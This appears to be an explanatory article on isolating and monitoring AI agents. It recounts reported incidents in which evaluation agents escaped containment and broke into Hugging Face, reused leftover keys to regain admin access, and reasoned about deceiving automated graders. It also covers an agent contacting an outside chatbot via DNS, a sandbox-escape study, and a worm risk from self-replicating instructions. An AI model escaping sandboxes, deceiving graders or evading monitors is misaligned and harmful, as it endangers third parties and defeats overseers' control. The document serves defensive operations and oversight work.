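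If Control Room crashes, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no model output until it works again. An outage can halt a lot of research, but an agent gains nothing by disabling the system. The shop could build a small version by having its harness check a list of permitted runs before each model request and stop if it can't reach the list.

Cutting off the model does not stop programs that the agent has already started. A script left running in the sandbox could keep sending requests, so the operator must also close the network and freeze the sandbox.

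Operators also need to be able to stop agents in groups, because the problem may be a single run, a type of task or the model itself. In July, OpenAI first stopped the evaluation that had triggered the alarm. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving the same family of research models, but six days later it found and stopped another version. Operators can't fully stop a model unless they know everywhere it is running, so the scheduler should refuse any run that isn't labeled with its model, task type and owner.

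OpenAI connected its alert with the break-in at Hugging Face with the help of files from an outside account that the agents had used. Responders preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

Leftover files can also help later agents. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Revoking a token achieves little if an agent still has the key that creates new ones. A clean-up should replace those keys, rebuild the affected machines, and move the evidence where agents cannot access it.

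### OpenAI's rules for alerts

OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the break-in began two weeks later. Better detection alone might not have prevented it, because responders had already found what the agents were doing.

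The rules OpenAI announced in its 26 August technical report make it harder to let such a run continue. They rely on a second model that checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

| Measure | Status when announced |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | In place for frontier training, evaluations and internal coding, and expanding to all work with tools |
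| Notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of a flag | System in place, with 30 minutes as a goal |
| Paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | In place |
| Pausing the activity if staff cannot conclusively call the alert false within 30 minutes | In place as a rule for staff |
| Ending an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page | Being built |
| Stopping work by workload, agent or evaluation type | Being built |
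| More sensors on host machines, tripwires and automatic probes | Being added |

Together, the two limits allow about an hour between a flag and a pause. That may be too slow for agents that can take over a service in less time, which is presumably why OpenAI also wanted automatic stops. But the pause rule shifts the burden of proof to those who think an alert is false. Under a similar rule in June, staff would have had to disprove an alert that was correct.

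OpenAI has since finished some of the missing parts. By November, Control Room covered all its frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's controls from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers every internal use that involves tools. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

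OpenAI says the monitoring it had by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though an incident is easier to catch once you know what it looked like. The models in this incident were also very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, and a model that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead at about 20%.

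A small operator can use a simpler rule. For the shop, a false alarm only delays a bug fix, so software should pause the agent immediately on any serious alert, and staff can investigate in the morning. Serious alerts would include use of the decoy credential, a change to the sandbox's limits, and contact between two runs.

### An acceptance test

Before the first real task, the operator should test the whole environment with the checks below. As with the earlier checks, a person or a script should run them directly, with administrator rights and no real credentials.

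| Property required | Harmless check | Expected result | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied destinations stay closed | Request a test page that the operator owns but has not approved, then an approved package | The page fails and the gateway logs it, while the package installs | Daily, and after any network change |
| Other tenants are out of reach | Leave a uniquely named file wherever one test customer can write, then search for it as another | No match | Weekly, and after any change to shared services |
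| Host files are unreadable | Put a marker file on the host and search for it from the sandbox | No match | After any update to the host, disk image or isolation software |
| Secrets stay outside | Put a fake secret in the credential store, then search the sandbox's files, settings and output | Only the short-lived session token appears | Whenever the agent gains a tool or service |
| Resource limits hold | Run a program that slowly requests more memory than its limit, while a second sandbox runs ordinary tests | The program stops at the limit, and the other tests finish normally | After any change to machines or packing |
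| Deletion works | Save a marker file, end the run, then search new sandboxes and stored snapshots after the deletion deadline | No match outside the records kept on purpose | Monthly, and after any change to snapshots |
| Records survive | Try to delete a test record with every credential the sandbox has | The storage refuses and logs the attempt | After any change to permissions |
| Alerts reach someone | Use the decoy credential at an unannounced hour | The person on call responds within the promised time | Monthly, sometimes at night |
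| The stop control works | Start several runs that print the time every second, then stop them by run, task type and model | Only the chosen runs stop, their tokens fail and their evidence remains | Monthly, and after any change to the harness or scheduler |

The operator should break each protection once on purpose, in a disposable copy, to confirm that the test reports the failure. Unattended agents should stay off until every row passes. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, a ready-made tool for testing agents' sandboxes, can save some of the scripting.

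Repeating the tests matters because the environment keeps changing. According to OpenAI's report, gaps often come from human error, or from several unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks. An agent's situation can also change during a single long run. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi argues that OpenAI relied on one assessment made at the start of the test. Each time a model gains a new capability, Alabi recommends reassessing what it can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

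These checks can find wrong settings but cannot rule out undiscovered flaws. OpenAI is therefore working towards having its own models continuously attack its research environment. Most operators cannot afford that, so they depend on other people's testing and should install updates quickly.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

The incidents of 2026 have led to two different conclusions. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes them to flaws in the evaluations and not to rogue models. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, divides the headlines into four kinds:

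- agents exploiting flaws in their containment, as at OpenAI
- a wrongly configured evaluation, as when Anthropic's test partner left internet access open
- programs on the host trusting what came out of the sandbox, which the security company Pillar Security reported in Cursor
- a controlled study in which Anthropic weakened the sandboxes on purpose

Miner writes for school districts, and notes that the first three involved infrastructure that their technology offices already manage.

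Much evidence supports this reading, including OpenAI's shared credential and the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. The cryptographer Matthew Green adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI rebuilt its package service without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. Competent administrators know how to prevent all of these problems.

Others think capable agents will find a fault in any complicated boundary. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes of this approach, "It won't work", and cites Dinaburg's experiment with QEMU. OpenAI's agents also used flaws that nobody had reported, so updates could not have fixed them. OpenAI concludes that operators should never assume any single control is fully robust, and should protect each thing that matters with several independent controls. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced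 Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't.

An event in September supports both sides. Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot. Unrestricted DNS lookups are a well-known weakness, so this was an ordinary fault. But OpenAI had spent two months closing such gaps, and the agent still found one. Most faults look ordinary once found. In practice, it matters whether the operator or the agent finds them first, which depends heavily on how capable the agent is and how hard it looks.

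*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Claude models on routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Those tested included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Both are easy for any operator to copy.

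OpenAI got a similar result in preliminary experiments. Using the instructions and harness from its Codex product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking evaluation to less than 1% of its earlier level. These large reductions don't replace a boundary. A 96% reduction from one case in three would still leave about one in 75. The rate in ordinary work should be much lower, because Siren's scenarios are meant to be tempting, but an operator with 10,000 tasks a day would still see rare behavior often.

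Stronger sandboxes would not stop a harmful message from spreading between agents through channels that the operators had approved. Messages in OpenAI's package service changed what the agents reading them did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that personal agents connected by email or shared documents have the same ingredients, which together make a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, though Green has not seen a case outside research. The risk is still speculative, but it follows from how these agents work.

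CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, makes a related distinction between reaching a resource and having the authority to act on it. The gym-booking assistant described earlier had permission to use the booking service, so even a perfect sandbox would not have changed the outcome.

Whiteley (2026) thinks in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that buyers cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one, and proposes scoring how well sandboxes contain agents. Whiteley heads Coder, which sells such environments and could benefit from a favorable score. The complaint is still fair, since vendors publish start-up times far more readily than the results of attacks on their sandboxes. To be useful, a score would have to be reported with the model that attacked the sandbox, the length of the attack and the access the model had, and updated as models improve. A single permanent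 grade could do harm if buyers relied on it and skipped their own tests.

For most coding agents, the configuration faults deserve attention first because they are common and easy to fix. An operator running models with strong hacking skills should spend at least as much effort on limiting and detecting damage as on the isolation boundary.

### Official requirements

As of early December 2026, no binding government rule appears to specify how to isolate an AI agent. The official documents that come closest have different kinds of authority.

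The six cyber agencies' *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is published guidance that organizations have no legal duty to follow. In the United States, NIST asked for information about securing agents, but the request imposes no requirements. Its questions covered monitoring, logging and incident response, and comments were due on 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST's separate paper on agents' identity and access is a draft.

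The replies to NIST give some idea of what a future standard might contain. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and controls that apply while the agent runs. Some respondents sell the controls they recommend. Cognition repeated its case for virtual machines. Several respondents considered logging standards underdeveloped, so two products that advertise "full audit logs" may record different things.

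Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not prescribe a type of sandbox, and it may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames for the July break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

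OpenAI has asked for stricter rules. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Neither proposal has legal force. For now, a buyer who wants a particular boundary, log or stopping time has to write it into the contract and test it.
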